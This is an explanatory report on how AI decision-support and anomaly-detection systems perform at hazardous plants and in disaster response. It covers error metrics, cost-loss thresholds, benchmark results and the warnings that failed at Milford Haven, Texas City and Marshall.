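# AI decision support for industrial hazards and disaster response, and its reliability under stress

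## What decision-support systems do and how their errors are counted

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a warning, forecast, diagnosis or recommended action, and leaves the decision to them. Operators of refineries, chemical works and other hazardous plants use these systems to catch faults before they cause fires or leaks. Emergency agencies use them to forecast floods and storms, spot wildfires and decide where to send help. Engineers have used statistical versions for many years. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data rather than from an engineer.

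Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* reports that power fluctuations at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, disrupted the steam supply and pressure disturbances shut down compressors, leaving control-room operators too little time to switch off non-critical equipment. Honeywell, which makes control systems, piloted software there that reads the plant's control data and predicts upsets. By Honeywell's own account, in Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology*, the software forecast five potential events on the delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil residue, an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. Calculating an error rate would require counting not only these five correct forecasts but also the forecast events that never happened and the upsets the software missed.

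An emergency agency has less control over its information, because much of it comes from other organisations. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on exercises with emergency managers and found that separate systems leave gaps in communication, data sharing and resource allocation. In a fairly simple case, California's state fire agency, CAL FIRE, and the camera network ALERTCalifornia use software to look for smoke in footage from 1,050 cameras and alert local fire departments. Kuglitsch and colleagues (2024) report in *Eos*, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that in its first two months the system identified 77 fires before anyone had reported them by telephone.

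### From measurement to action

Both examples follow the same chain. An instrument takes a measurement, software infers something from it, a screen or message presents a warning or recommendation, a person decides, and someone or something carries out the decision. This chain is older than machine learning. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a safety alarm as a sensor, an annunciator, a response by the operator and an output element such as a valve. A decision-support system adds a larger inference between the sensor and the annunciator. A conventional alarm compares one reading with one limit, whereas a predictive model may combine many readings to estimate the state of the process in ten minutes.

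A fault at any link can make the whole chain fail, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which link was responsible. Google's Android Earthquake Alert System pools accelerometer readings from phones, detects earthquakes on Google's servers and sends alerts for those of magnitude 4.5 or above. During the 2023 earthquakes on the border of Türkiye and Syria, the alerts reportedly reached people inconsistently, although the largest shocks were well over the threshold and many people in the region had Android phones. Kuglitsch and colleagues complain in Eos that Google published too little for outsiders to know whether the fault lay in training the model, detecting the earthquakes or triggering the alerts.

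The earthquake system is an example of automatic action, in which an alert goes out or a valve closes without waiting for a person's approval. A single plant usually has both advice and automatic action. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight other agencies from seven countries, sorts the uses of AI by their level in the plant's control hierarchy. Among local controllers, some devices run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or hold the equipment in a known safe state. One level up, models check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. At the site level, they predict maintenance needs and give recommendations. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically run even further from the equipment, on the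 business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

### The layers that protect a plant

Plant designers assume that every piece of equipment will eventually fail, so they put several layers of protection between a fault and an accident. The international standard for the process industries, in its Indian edition *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), shows these layers as nested rings. The innermost is regulatory control, the equipment that continuously keeps pressures, temperatures and flows near their targets. The next is prevention, which includes alarms that call for corrective action by the operator, mechanical devices such as relief valves, and the safety instrumented system, which is independent equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a fixed limit is crossed. The outer rings are measures to limit the damage, then evacuation of the site, and finally the response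 of the surrounding community.

Engineers assign a failure rate to each of these layers. They must assume that control equipment fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it meets the safety standard. For operators, HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical rate of one failure to act correctly in every 10 demands, and one in 100 at best, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A safety instrumented function of level 2, on a scale that runs to 4, must fail in no more than one demand in 100. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that if the controls fail once every 11 years, a typical operator will fail to correct the problem about once every 110 years, and the operator and safety system will both fail less than once every 11,000 years.

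The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and often they do not. *Functional safety* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), the Indian edition of the standard's guidelines, gives the example of a safety system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two such systems do not reduce risk by a factor of 10 million, because the same design error, maintenance mistake, plugged connection or lightning strike may disable both. According to the guidelines, sharing sensors between the control system and the safety system is very likely to introduce such common failures.

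Advice to operators normally enters at the layer of alarms and human response. It can improve that layer, most obviously by giving the operator more time, but the layer does not become a safety instrumented system. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* points out that, unlike a relief valve, which acts automatically, a response to an alarm is manual and subject to human error. A company may claim that an alarm and its operator reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 if the response is written down, the operator is trained in it and there is enough time to carry it out. To claim more, the company has to design the entire loop to the safety standard, from the sensor through the person to the valve. If loss of control would create the hazard, the alarm should not depend on the sensor that the controller uses. Software that takes its data from the control system may well break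 this condition, since a stuck pressure gauge would then mislead the controller, the software and the operator at once, and only the safety system's own gauge would still be right.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A system that gives yes-or-no warnings has four possible outcomes: a hit, a false alarm, a miss, or silence when nothing happens. Recall is the share of hazardous events that the system warns about. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by a hazardous event. The base rate is how often the event occurs in the situations the system watches. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful hours, days or places in which the system gives a warning. It is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that turn out to be false, but the two can differ greatly.

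Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hours. A monitoring system has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per hour, which sounds excellent. The expected counts over 10,000 hours are these:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.99 | 99.99 | 100.98 |
| No alarm | 0.01 | 9,899.01 | 9,899.02 |
| Total | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

Of about 101 alarms, one is real, so precision is just under 1%. The operators would see a false alarm every four days or so and a real one about every 14 months. In general, precision equals *sH* / (*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*), where *s* is the base rate, *H* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate. When *s* is tiny, the second term of the denominator dominates, so improving recall hardly helps. Even perfect recall would leave precision at about 1% here, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. Overall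 accuracy is also a poor guide, because the system is right in 99% of hours but one that never warned would be right in 99.99% of them.

The chance of a hazard in a given hour rises from 0.01% to nearly 1% if the alarm sounds, and falls to about one in a million if it doesn't. Whether a 1% chance justifies a response depends on how expensive or disruptive the response would be.

Three more terms describe qualities the table leaves out. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event, or between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. The 12 minutes at Port Arthur have to cover reading, believing and acting on the prediction, plus the time the process takes to respond. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, the event should happen on about one in five of the days with a 20% forecast. Distribution shift is a difference between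 the conditions in a model's training data and those in which people use it. CISA and its partners warn that a model can lose accuracy as it receives new kinds of data, and that a change in the production process may be enough to cause this.

### When a small probability justifies acting

Meteorologists have long used the simple cost-loss model to connect a forecast with a decision. Richardson sets it out for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in *Predictability and economic value*. Protective action costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss *L*, so if its probability is *q*, not acting costs *qL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *q* exceeds *C*/*L*.

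The derivation assumes that acting averts the whole loss, which is rarely true of disasters. If acting averts only a fraction *e* of the loss, the average cost of acting becomes *C* + (1 − *e*)*qL*, and the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). The general rule is to act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting averts.

The threshold can be very low for an evacuation. If moving people out of a river district would cost $1 million and prevent $100 million worth of deaths and injuries in a flood, the threshold is 1%. At a 2% chance of flooding, staying would cost $2 million on average, twice as much as leaving, even though 49 of 50 such evacuations would turn out to be unnecessary. Damage to houses is left out because the flood would ruin them either way. If half the residents refused to leave and the evacuation still cost $1 million, the threshold would double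 to 2%, and evacuating would cost as much as it saved on average. If only a quarter left, the threshold would be 4%, and the evacuation would no longer be justified at a 2% chance of flooding.

The same arithmetic applies to the alarm with 1% precision. Each alarm has a 0.98% chance of being real, so a response is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 1% of the loss it would prevent in a real event. Sending someone to look at a pump probably meets that test, but shutting down a refinery unit may not. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary downtime, distraction and further human error, according to CISA and its partners.

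Because costs and losses differ, no single threshold suits every user. Richardson cites studies that put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.03 for drying raisins, between 0.01 and 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and at 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He also examined forecasts of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, because it warned too seldom for people with much to lose and too often for people whose precautions were expensive. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts of the same situation whose spread expresses uncertainty. Probabilities from an ensemble gave every user more value when each chose their own threshold. Choosing thresholds this way works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If events given a 2% probability actually happen 0.5% of the time, the evacuation above is a mistake.

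The model also requires a price on every consequence, including lives, and treats the decision as a single choice, although an agency can often wait for the next forecast if it accepts less lead time. It minimises the average loss over many occasions, which may not be what an agency wants. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses over a month were lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but losses in an unusually bad month were lowest at a rate of 23%. An agency that fears one ruinous season more than many needless precautions can therefore reasonably accept frequent false alarms.

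### What stress does to the figures

A decision-support system is under stress when data are missing, sensors have failed, conditions have no precedent in the record, staff are overloaded or communications are down. Each condition affects a different part of the process. Barr and colleagues treat missing and degraded data, including the loss of an entire type of data, as a design problem for emergency systems. Unprecedented conditions are the most severe form of distribution shift. Overload affects the people using the system. Operators at one US plant had more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before a fatal chemical release, according to Safety+Health's *Fatal chemical release prompts safety board’s call for ‘preventive safeguards’*. This was an extreme case of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can read and act on them. When communications fail, a correct warning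 sent over the internet doesn't reach people who have lost their connection.

These conditions tend to occur together, because the storm that causes the flood also cuts the power and submerges the gauges. Error rates measured in ordinary operation then no longer apply, and they can change in unexpected directions. Take the monitoring system from the table and suppose that a storm raises the base rate to 1 hour in 100, while failing sensors lower recall to 60% and raise the false-alarm rate to 5%. Precision rises from 1% to about 11% because hazards are now more common. But the system misses 4 in 10 hazards, and a hazard is about 4,000 times as likely during an hour with no alarm as it was during such an hour in calm conditions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or its lack of a warning, against other available evidence. An operator with this bias would still treat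 the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety.

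## Detecting abnormal conditions in an industrial plant

Engineers may base the limits for a conventional alarm on the equipment's design or on past readings. A common statistical choice is three standard deviations above and below the normal average. Such alarms are inexpensive, and an operator can see at once why one has sounded. But each alarm checks only one sensor, so it can miss a fault that changes the relationship between two readings while both stay in their usual range.

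Suppose that a valve controls the flow of liquid to a reactor. In normal operation the valve is 50% open on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the flow averages 100 cubic metres per hour, with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm sounds if either reading is more than three standard deviations from its average, which means outside 35–65% for the valve or 70–130 cubic metres per hour for the flow. The two readings normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. When deposits partly block the pipe, the controller opens the valve to 57.5%, but the flow falls to 85. Something is clearly wrong, because that opening would normally give a flow of about 114. Yet neither alarm sounds, because each reading is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. Tighter limits would not help much, because about 13% of normal readings are at least that far from the average.

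### Monitoring the relationship between readings

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds how correlated readings normally vary together. According to Blakely's *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), process engineers had worked out how to monitor plants with PCA by the early 1990s.

Engineers begin with a record of normal operation. They scale each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that pressures and temperatures count equally. They compute the principal components. The first component is the weighted combination of variables that varies most, the second is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Engineers keep the first few, which account for most of the variation, and treat the rest as noise. For each new sample, the software calculates a score for each retained component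 and reconstructs all the readings from those scores alone.

Two statistics measure how unusual the sample is. Hotelling's T-squared is its distance from the average within the normal pattern, and the squared prediction error (SPE) is its departure from that pattern. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) gives both in matrix form. Written out as sums, they are:

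*T*² = *t*₁²/*λ*₁ + … + *t*ₖ²/*λ*ₖ

SPE = (*z*₁ − *ẑ*₁)² + … + (*z*ₘ − *ẑ*ₘ)²

Here *t* is a component's score, *λ* is the variance of that score in normal operation, *z* is a scaled reading, *ẑ* is its reconstruction, *k* is the number of retained components and *m* is the number of variables. Dividing by *λ* gives a large movement little weight if the plant often moves that way.

With only the valve and the flow, the first component is the sum of the two scaled readings divided by √2. Its variance is 1.9, which is 95% of the total. The second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 0.1, and the monitor discards it. If the data follow a bell curve, 99% of normal samples have a T-squared below 6.6 and an SPE below 0.66. The table compares the blocked pipe with a period of high throughput:

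| | Valve opening | Flow (m³/h) | T-squared (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked pipe | 57.5% | 85 | 0 | 4.5 |
| High throughput | 64% | 128 | 8.3 | 0 |

The blockage pushes the two readings in opposite directions, so their sum does not change and T-squared is zero, but the SPE is nearly seven times its limit. High throughput raises both readings and keeps the normal relationship between them, so the SPE is zero, but T-squared is over its limit. The T-squared alarm would be false if the operators had raised production on purpose.

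*Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) derives the limit for T-squared from the F distribution, assuming the data follow a bell curve, which plant data may not do. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework of AI agents for running chemical processes through faults, therefore uses either this theoretical limit or the 99th percentile of its training data, whichever is larger. Even a correct 99% limit gives about five false crossings a day for each statistic if the plant takes a reading every three minutes. *OperAItor* confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples over the limit, which filters out brief crossings but delays confirmation by two sampling intervals. Its 42 inputs include controller outputs, because a controller can hold a temperature at its target by moving a valve further and further.

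### What neural networks change

PCA can represent only straight-line relationships, and its basic form treats each sample separately. An autoencoder can also learn curved relationships, such as a flow that levels off as a valve approaches fully open. It is a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and, ideally, abnormal ones badly, so its reconstruction error can be used in the same way as the SPE.

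A sequence model relaxes the second restriction. This model, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, uses earlier readings to predict later ones, and the system raises an alarm when a measurement differs greatly from the prediction. It can therefore detect a temperature that is within limits and consistent with the other sensors but is rising when it should be steady.

None of these detectors needs examples of faults for training, but an alarm means only that the plant's current data differ from the detector's training data, and someone still has to find out why.

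An operator can start a diagnosis by checking how much each variable contributes to the error. In the example above, the valve and the flow each contribute half of the SPE of 4.5. This directs the operator to the right line but doesn't show whether the pipe is blocked or the flow meter is wrong. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated plant, where the fault was a change in the temperature of a reactor's incoming cooling water. The flow of cooling water contributed most to the error, which was a useful clue, but the flow had changed because the controller was compensating for the fault.

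The other way is to train a classifier on labelled examples of each fault. In the same study, a bidirectional LSTM identified the correct fault 99% of the time, compared with 93% and 91% for two methods based on decision trees. The training data came from simulations covering 400 days and 20 known fault types, and few if any plants have a comparable record of their own failures. Such a classifier can also only label a new fault as one of the 20 known types.

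Some researchers hope to read the cause of a fault from the network's weights. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, tested this on a network that learns how much attention to give each pair of sensors. None of the ten pairs it weighted most heavily matched any of 22 known physical connections in the plant, whereas four of the ten most correlated pairs did. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026), which uses a method designed to learn causes, reports a learned graph that does agree with the workings of the process. An operator has little reason to trust such a graph as a diagnosis until someone has checked it against the plant's diagrams.

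### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

All three studies used the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a real industrial process that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The simulated plant uses a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper to turn four reactants into two products. The model produces 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements, 19 chemical analyses and 11 valve positions or flow settings. A widely used dataset contains 500 normal runs of 25 hours for training and 500 test runs of 48 hours for each of 20 faults, with the fault starting eight hours into the run. The faults include sudden changes in feeds and temperatures, random variations, a slow drift in the reaction and sticking valves.

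In their comparison of detectors, Ammar Khodja and colleagues gave the accuracy of five methods on 17 of the faults. These four show how much the results vary, in percent:

| Fault | Fixed limits | PCA | Autoencoder | Linear ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water, sudden change | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| Condenser cooling water, sudden change | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
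| Temperature of feed C, random variation | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| Undisclosed fault 19 | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

The linear ensemble predicts each variable from all the others by ordinary regression and combines the errors. It did best or nearly best on almost every fault, although it is far simpler than an LSTM. The abstract gives its accuracy as 80% to 100%, but it scored below 80% on five of the 17 faults. Fixed limits beat PCA on every fault, which is surprising given the blocked-pipe example, possibly because an alarm from any one of 53 sensors counted. If the sensors were independent, at least one would be outside its three-standard-deviation limits in 13% of normal samples. The table does not show how many false alarms the fixed limits gave, because accuracy combines false alarms with missed faults.

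The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, has a similar problem on this benchmark. A fault is present for 40 of the 48 hours in a standard test run, so a detector that sounded an alarm at every sample would have a precision of 83%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.91. The best method in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* scored slightly less, at 0.896. That method may well be much better than a constant alarm, but only its false-alarm rate can show whether it is.

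Many studies also leave out three faults that researchers widely regard as undetectable. Ammar Khodja and colleagues included them when testing their graph network. They measured the probability that a faulty sample gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, which would be 0.5 with guessing. The average was 0.77 over all 20 faults and 0.82 without those three. The network scored only 0.515 on the sudden change in reactor cooling water, which most methods in the table detected easily. This is probably because the researchers subtracted the average from each window of data before analysing it, which removes much of the evidence of a lasting shift.

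Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate before measuring detection, so each detection rate can be compared with a known rate of false alarms. With a decision every 30 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. At the lower rate, the best of four classical detectors, including PCA, flagged every disturbed sample for six of seven disturbances on the Tennessee Eastman simulator. The better of two neural networks flagged at least 89% of disturbed samples for only two of the seven. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks rather than natural faults.

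None of these scores measures delay, but the benchmark's sampling schedule sets a minimum. With readings every three minutes, a rule that requires three consecutive abnormal samples takes at least six minutes to trigger after the first one. The product analysers take a sample every 15 minutes and need another 15 to return the result, so a change in composition may take half an hour to appear, which is longer than the 12 minutes of warning that Honeywell reports from Port Arthur.

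### From the simulator to real equipment

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 detectors on the simulator and on a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators, and the team ran it with water, a butanol-water mixture and a mixture of ethers. Some faults, such as clogging and operating errors, arose naturally, and the team induced others. The detectors' average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant, where no detector exceeded 0.718 with any of the three liquids.

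They offer three main reasons. The plant's sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones. Its faults developed gradually, whereas the simulator mostly introduces them as sudden, lasting changes. The plant's controllers also compensated for faults, so the faults didn't show up in the measurements the controllers were holding steady. The benchmark is also easy to do well on. In a study they cite, an untrained neural network scored above 0.93.

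Faults made up between a quarter and two-fifths of the pilot plant's test data. In a working plant, where faults are rarer, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give much lower precision. A pilot plant also cannot safely reproduce a severe equipment failure or a chain of failures, so neither kind of test shows how a detector would perform in the most serious accidents.

Blakely found a similar drop between the simulator and a sodium test loop, a real facility with 143 channels of data. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

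| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Artificial flow oscillation | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes to settings | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |

The loop and the simulator are different processes, so the gap may not be due to simulation alone. Blakely also added the disturbances to recorded data, so no controller could react to them and hide them. Sensor drift could be harder to detect in a running plant.

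The two studies disagree about neural networks. Hartung and colleagues found that the best neural networks beat the best classical method on their plant, with average scores of 0.624 and 0.562, while Blakely found that neural networks did much worse. In each study, more methods of the winning type were tested (26 against 4 in one, 4 against 2 in the other), which gave that type more chances to produce the best score. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, Krasnikov, Meitz and Bagheri (2026) found that autoencoders consistently beat isolation forest, a classical method, on data from working machinery, but isolation forest was the only classical method they describe as a baseline. A plant would do better to test several methods on its own records than to rely on any published ranking.

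### Failed sensors, new operating modes and few examples

What a detector measures can matter more than how sophisticated it is. One of Blakely's classical detectors looked for changes in how fast each reading moved. It ranked sensors frozen at abnormal values as less suspicious than healthy ones, because a frozen reading does not fluctuate. PCA separated the same frozen readings from normal ones perfectly. The first detector also missed a constant offset, since adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences between them unchanged. Running two detectors that measure different things makes it less likely that such faults will be missed, although no method in the study caught a replay of earlier normal readings.

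A change of operating mode causes the opposite problem by making a healthy plant look abnormal. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses an extended Tennessee Eastman simulator that can switch from equal amounts of its two products to a 90:10 ratio, which alters the flows, pressures and temperatures. A detector trained only on the first mode will tend to treat the second as a fault. If engineers train it on both modes together, the range it accepts as normal may become broad enough to include moderate faults. Ammar Khodja and colleagues propose a separate model of normal operation for each mode, plus a model of the permitted transitions, but they have so far tested their network only under fixed conditions. An earlier proposal, *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020), adapts PCA to learn each new mode while retaining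 the previous ones. Both approaches need data from the new mode, which a plant lacks when it first runs that way.

A shortage of fault examples seems to harm detection less than diagnosis. Faults made up only 4% of the training data for the ether mixture at the Munich plant, compared with 20% for water and 24% for butanol, yet the detectors' average F1 score was highest on the ethers. Three datasets from one plant are weak evidence, but the result is expected for detectors that learn mainly from normal operation. The shortage still makes recall hard to measure, because if only three faults were recorded, a detector that catches them all might still miss a large share of future ones.

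### Evidence from working plants

Tests on records from full-scale plants are still uncommon, partly because companies keep their data private. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, along with data from laboratory and pilot plants. They could not disclose every detail of the BASF process, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out why a detector failed.

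*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) examines records from a French nuclear power station. Most detectors found the obvious clusters of anomalies but rarely caught isolated ones. Many also raised the same false alarms. Two of these, in July 2012 and July 2013, coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns, so the detectors had correctly found something unusual that the operators already knew about. A third, in March 2007, followed high river flow and a peak spring tide, which make clogging likely. Staff may have prevented an emergency shutdown by acting early, in which case the alarm was a useful warning wrongly counted as false.

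None of this shows how often a detector prevents accidents, though some publications give figures. Ziani, Hassall and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management* that AI-based monitoring reduces the rate of events by 30% and that predictive maintenance cuts breakdowns and unplanned downtime by about half. They cite another publication for these figures but do not describe the plants, the period or the basis of comparison. Honeywell's five reported successes at Port Arthur do not establish a detection rate either.

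## Industrial accidents in which warnings did not help the operators

A warning prevents an accident only if someone believes it and acts on it in time. At two refineries and on one oil pipeline, operators had instruments and alarms but misunderstood what was happening until it was too late. None of these accidents involved modern AI, but a newer advisory tool would depend on similar sensors, displays and people, so it could fail for the same reasons.

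### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff spent the next five hours trying to bring them back to normal. During that time they pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut. The liquid escaped into the flare system, which was designed mainly for gas, and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, injuring 26 people.

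According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed a valve as open when it was stuck shut. The operators therefore had reason to think that liquid was leaving the vessel, and they kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. Their screens gave no overview of the process that might have corrected the mistake, and there were too many alarms for those to correct it either. The report found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and respond to each one.

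HSE also blamed poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. The investigators recommended that companies make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish from the rest and limit the total number of alarms to what an operator can monitor. They wanted screens to show how much material was entering and leaving each part of the plant, and staff to have guidance on when to shut down. They also advised companies not to make a plant's ultimate safety depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

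An advisory tool in that control room would have made matters worse if it had only added another alarm to the 275. To be useful, it would have had to identify which alarms had a common cause and put the overfilling vessel at the top of the list. It would also have had to allow for the reported valve position being wrong, because otherwise it could have grouped the alarms under the wrong explanation.

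### Texas City, 2005

Eleven years later, a similar overfilling caused a much deadlier accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, staff were restarting a unit that rearranges hydrocarbon molecules to make better petrol. One of its distillation towers flooded, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded. The blasts killed 15 workers and injured 180, many of them in or near work trailers, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

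The night shift had filled the base of the tower until the level gauge read 100%, and left it with the high-level alarm on. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, which summarises BP's investigation, says the day shift began feeding the tower again at 9:52 a.m., at a rate of 20,000 barrels a day. Because the first alarm was already on, it could not alert the operators to any further rise in the level. A second, independent high-level alarm should have sounded but did not.

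The level gauge was misleading because it covered only the bottom few feet of a 170-foot tower. It measured the upward force of the liquid on a submerged weight. This force depends on how much of the weight is under the liquid and on the liquid's density. Once liquid covers the weight completely, a further rise in level does not change the reading, but heating the liquid lowers it by making the liquid less dense. If the density falls by a fifth, a reading of 100% falls to 80%, even if the tower is still filling. CSB's final report describes a decline of about this size on the day of the accident. The operators saw a high but slowly falling level and did not realise that the tower was nearly full.

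Other measurements could have exposed the error. No liquid left the base of the tower until about 1:00 p.m., when the operators had been feeding it for 3 hours and 8 minutes. At 20,000 barrels a day, they had added about 2,600 barrels. The drum and stack meant to catch any release could hold about 390. A running total of the liquid entering and leaving the tower would have shown that the level could not be falling.

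CSB said in its preliminary findings that BP should not have started the tower, because its level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already faulty. Earlier startups had also produced high levels and pressures, so the operators had seen abnormal readings before without a disaster. BP at first focused on individuals. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that the company announced disciplinary action against supervisors and hourly workers responsible for the unit, and fired several employees. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* attributes the accident to the organisation as a whole. The board called on the US workplace safety regulator to inspect refineries more often and to make companies assess how mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts affect safety. It also recommended that the refinery's displays show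 the balance of material in each distillation tower, much as HSE had recommended after Milford Haven.

A newer tool would need to compare the reported level with the accumulated difference between inflow and outflow, and show the operators which instrument appears unreliable. A detector trained on normal production might not manage this, because a tower that is starting up can properly receive liquid for a while before any leaves. The tool would also need to treat a faulty level gauge as a reason to delay the startup, rather than replace the reading with an estimate and continue.

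### Marshall, 2010

The operators of the Enbridge pipeline had much better evidence than those at Texas City, and a specialist to interpret it. Line 6B carries crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and Enbridge ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the accident in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The line burst near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The control centre learned of it more than 17 hours later, when a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek. By then the line had lost about 843,000 gallons, 81% of it from two attempts to restart the line. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by July 2012.

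Enbridge's leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, used live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density to calculate how much oil should be moving through each section of pipeline. It compared the result with the flow meters and raised an alarm if the difference was too large. The most serious alarm was for an imbalance measured over 5 minutes, which indicated the largest leaks. Smaller leaks triggered alarms for imbalances measured over 20 minutes or two hours. Control-room staff had no training in the software, so they asked an analyst to explain its alarms.

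| Time | What the instruments showed | What the staff concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58–6:05 p.m. | 11 alarms in five minutes, including the most serious leak alarm; zero pressure at Marshall | The shutdown had left vapour in the line |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | Repeated leak alarms; almost no pressure at Marshall; little oil reaching Sarnia | The line had drained and was filling up again |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | More leak alarms; pressure still no higher than 4 pounds per square inch | The same |
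| 10:16 a.m. | Records of a large pressure drop the evening before | The computer or the instruments might be wrong |

The staff attributed the readings to column separation, which occurs when the pressure in a pipeline drops so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the column of liquid. The usual remedy is to raise the pressure, often by pumping in more oil. A rupture also causes low pressure and missing oil, so the readings fitted both explanations, but pumping more oil into a ruptured pipeline makes the spill larger.

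The staff had some reason to prefer the harmless explanation, column separation. One analyst told NTSB that, in a typical shift, it accounted for three of five calls about leak alarms. Few of the staff had ever experienced a rupture. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz gave a rough estimate that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. His estimate is for pipelines in general, but it illustrates how frequent false alarms encourage staff to discount a real one.

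The operators accepted the analyst's diagnosis of column separation without checking Line 6B's alarm history or elevation profile. Only three alarms on the line had been attributed to column separation in the previous year, and none came from near Marshall. The land there is also fairly flat, whereas column separation usually occurs where a line climbs.

Suppose only 1% of leak alarms are real, and two independent checks each find a fact that is 20 times as likely in a rupture as in column separation. Together, these facts raise the probability of a rupture from 1% to about 80%. Another alarm from the same software adds much less, because a software error could have caused both alarms. The software did have an error that morning, because nobody had updated it to reflect the closed valves at another pumping station, and this produced extra signs of column separation.

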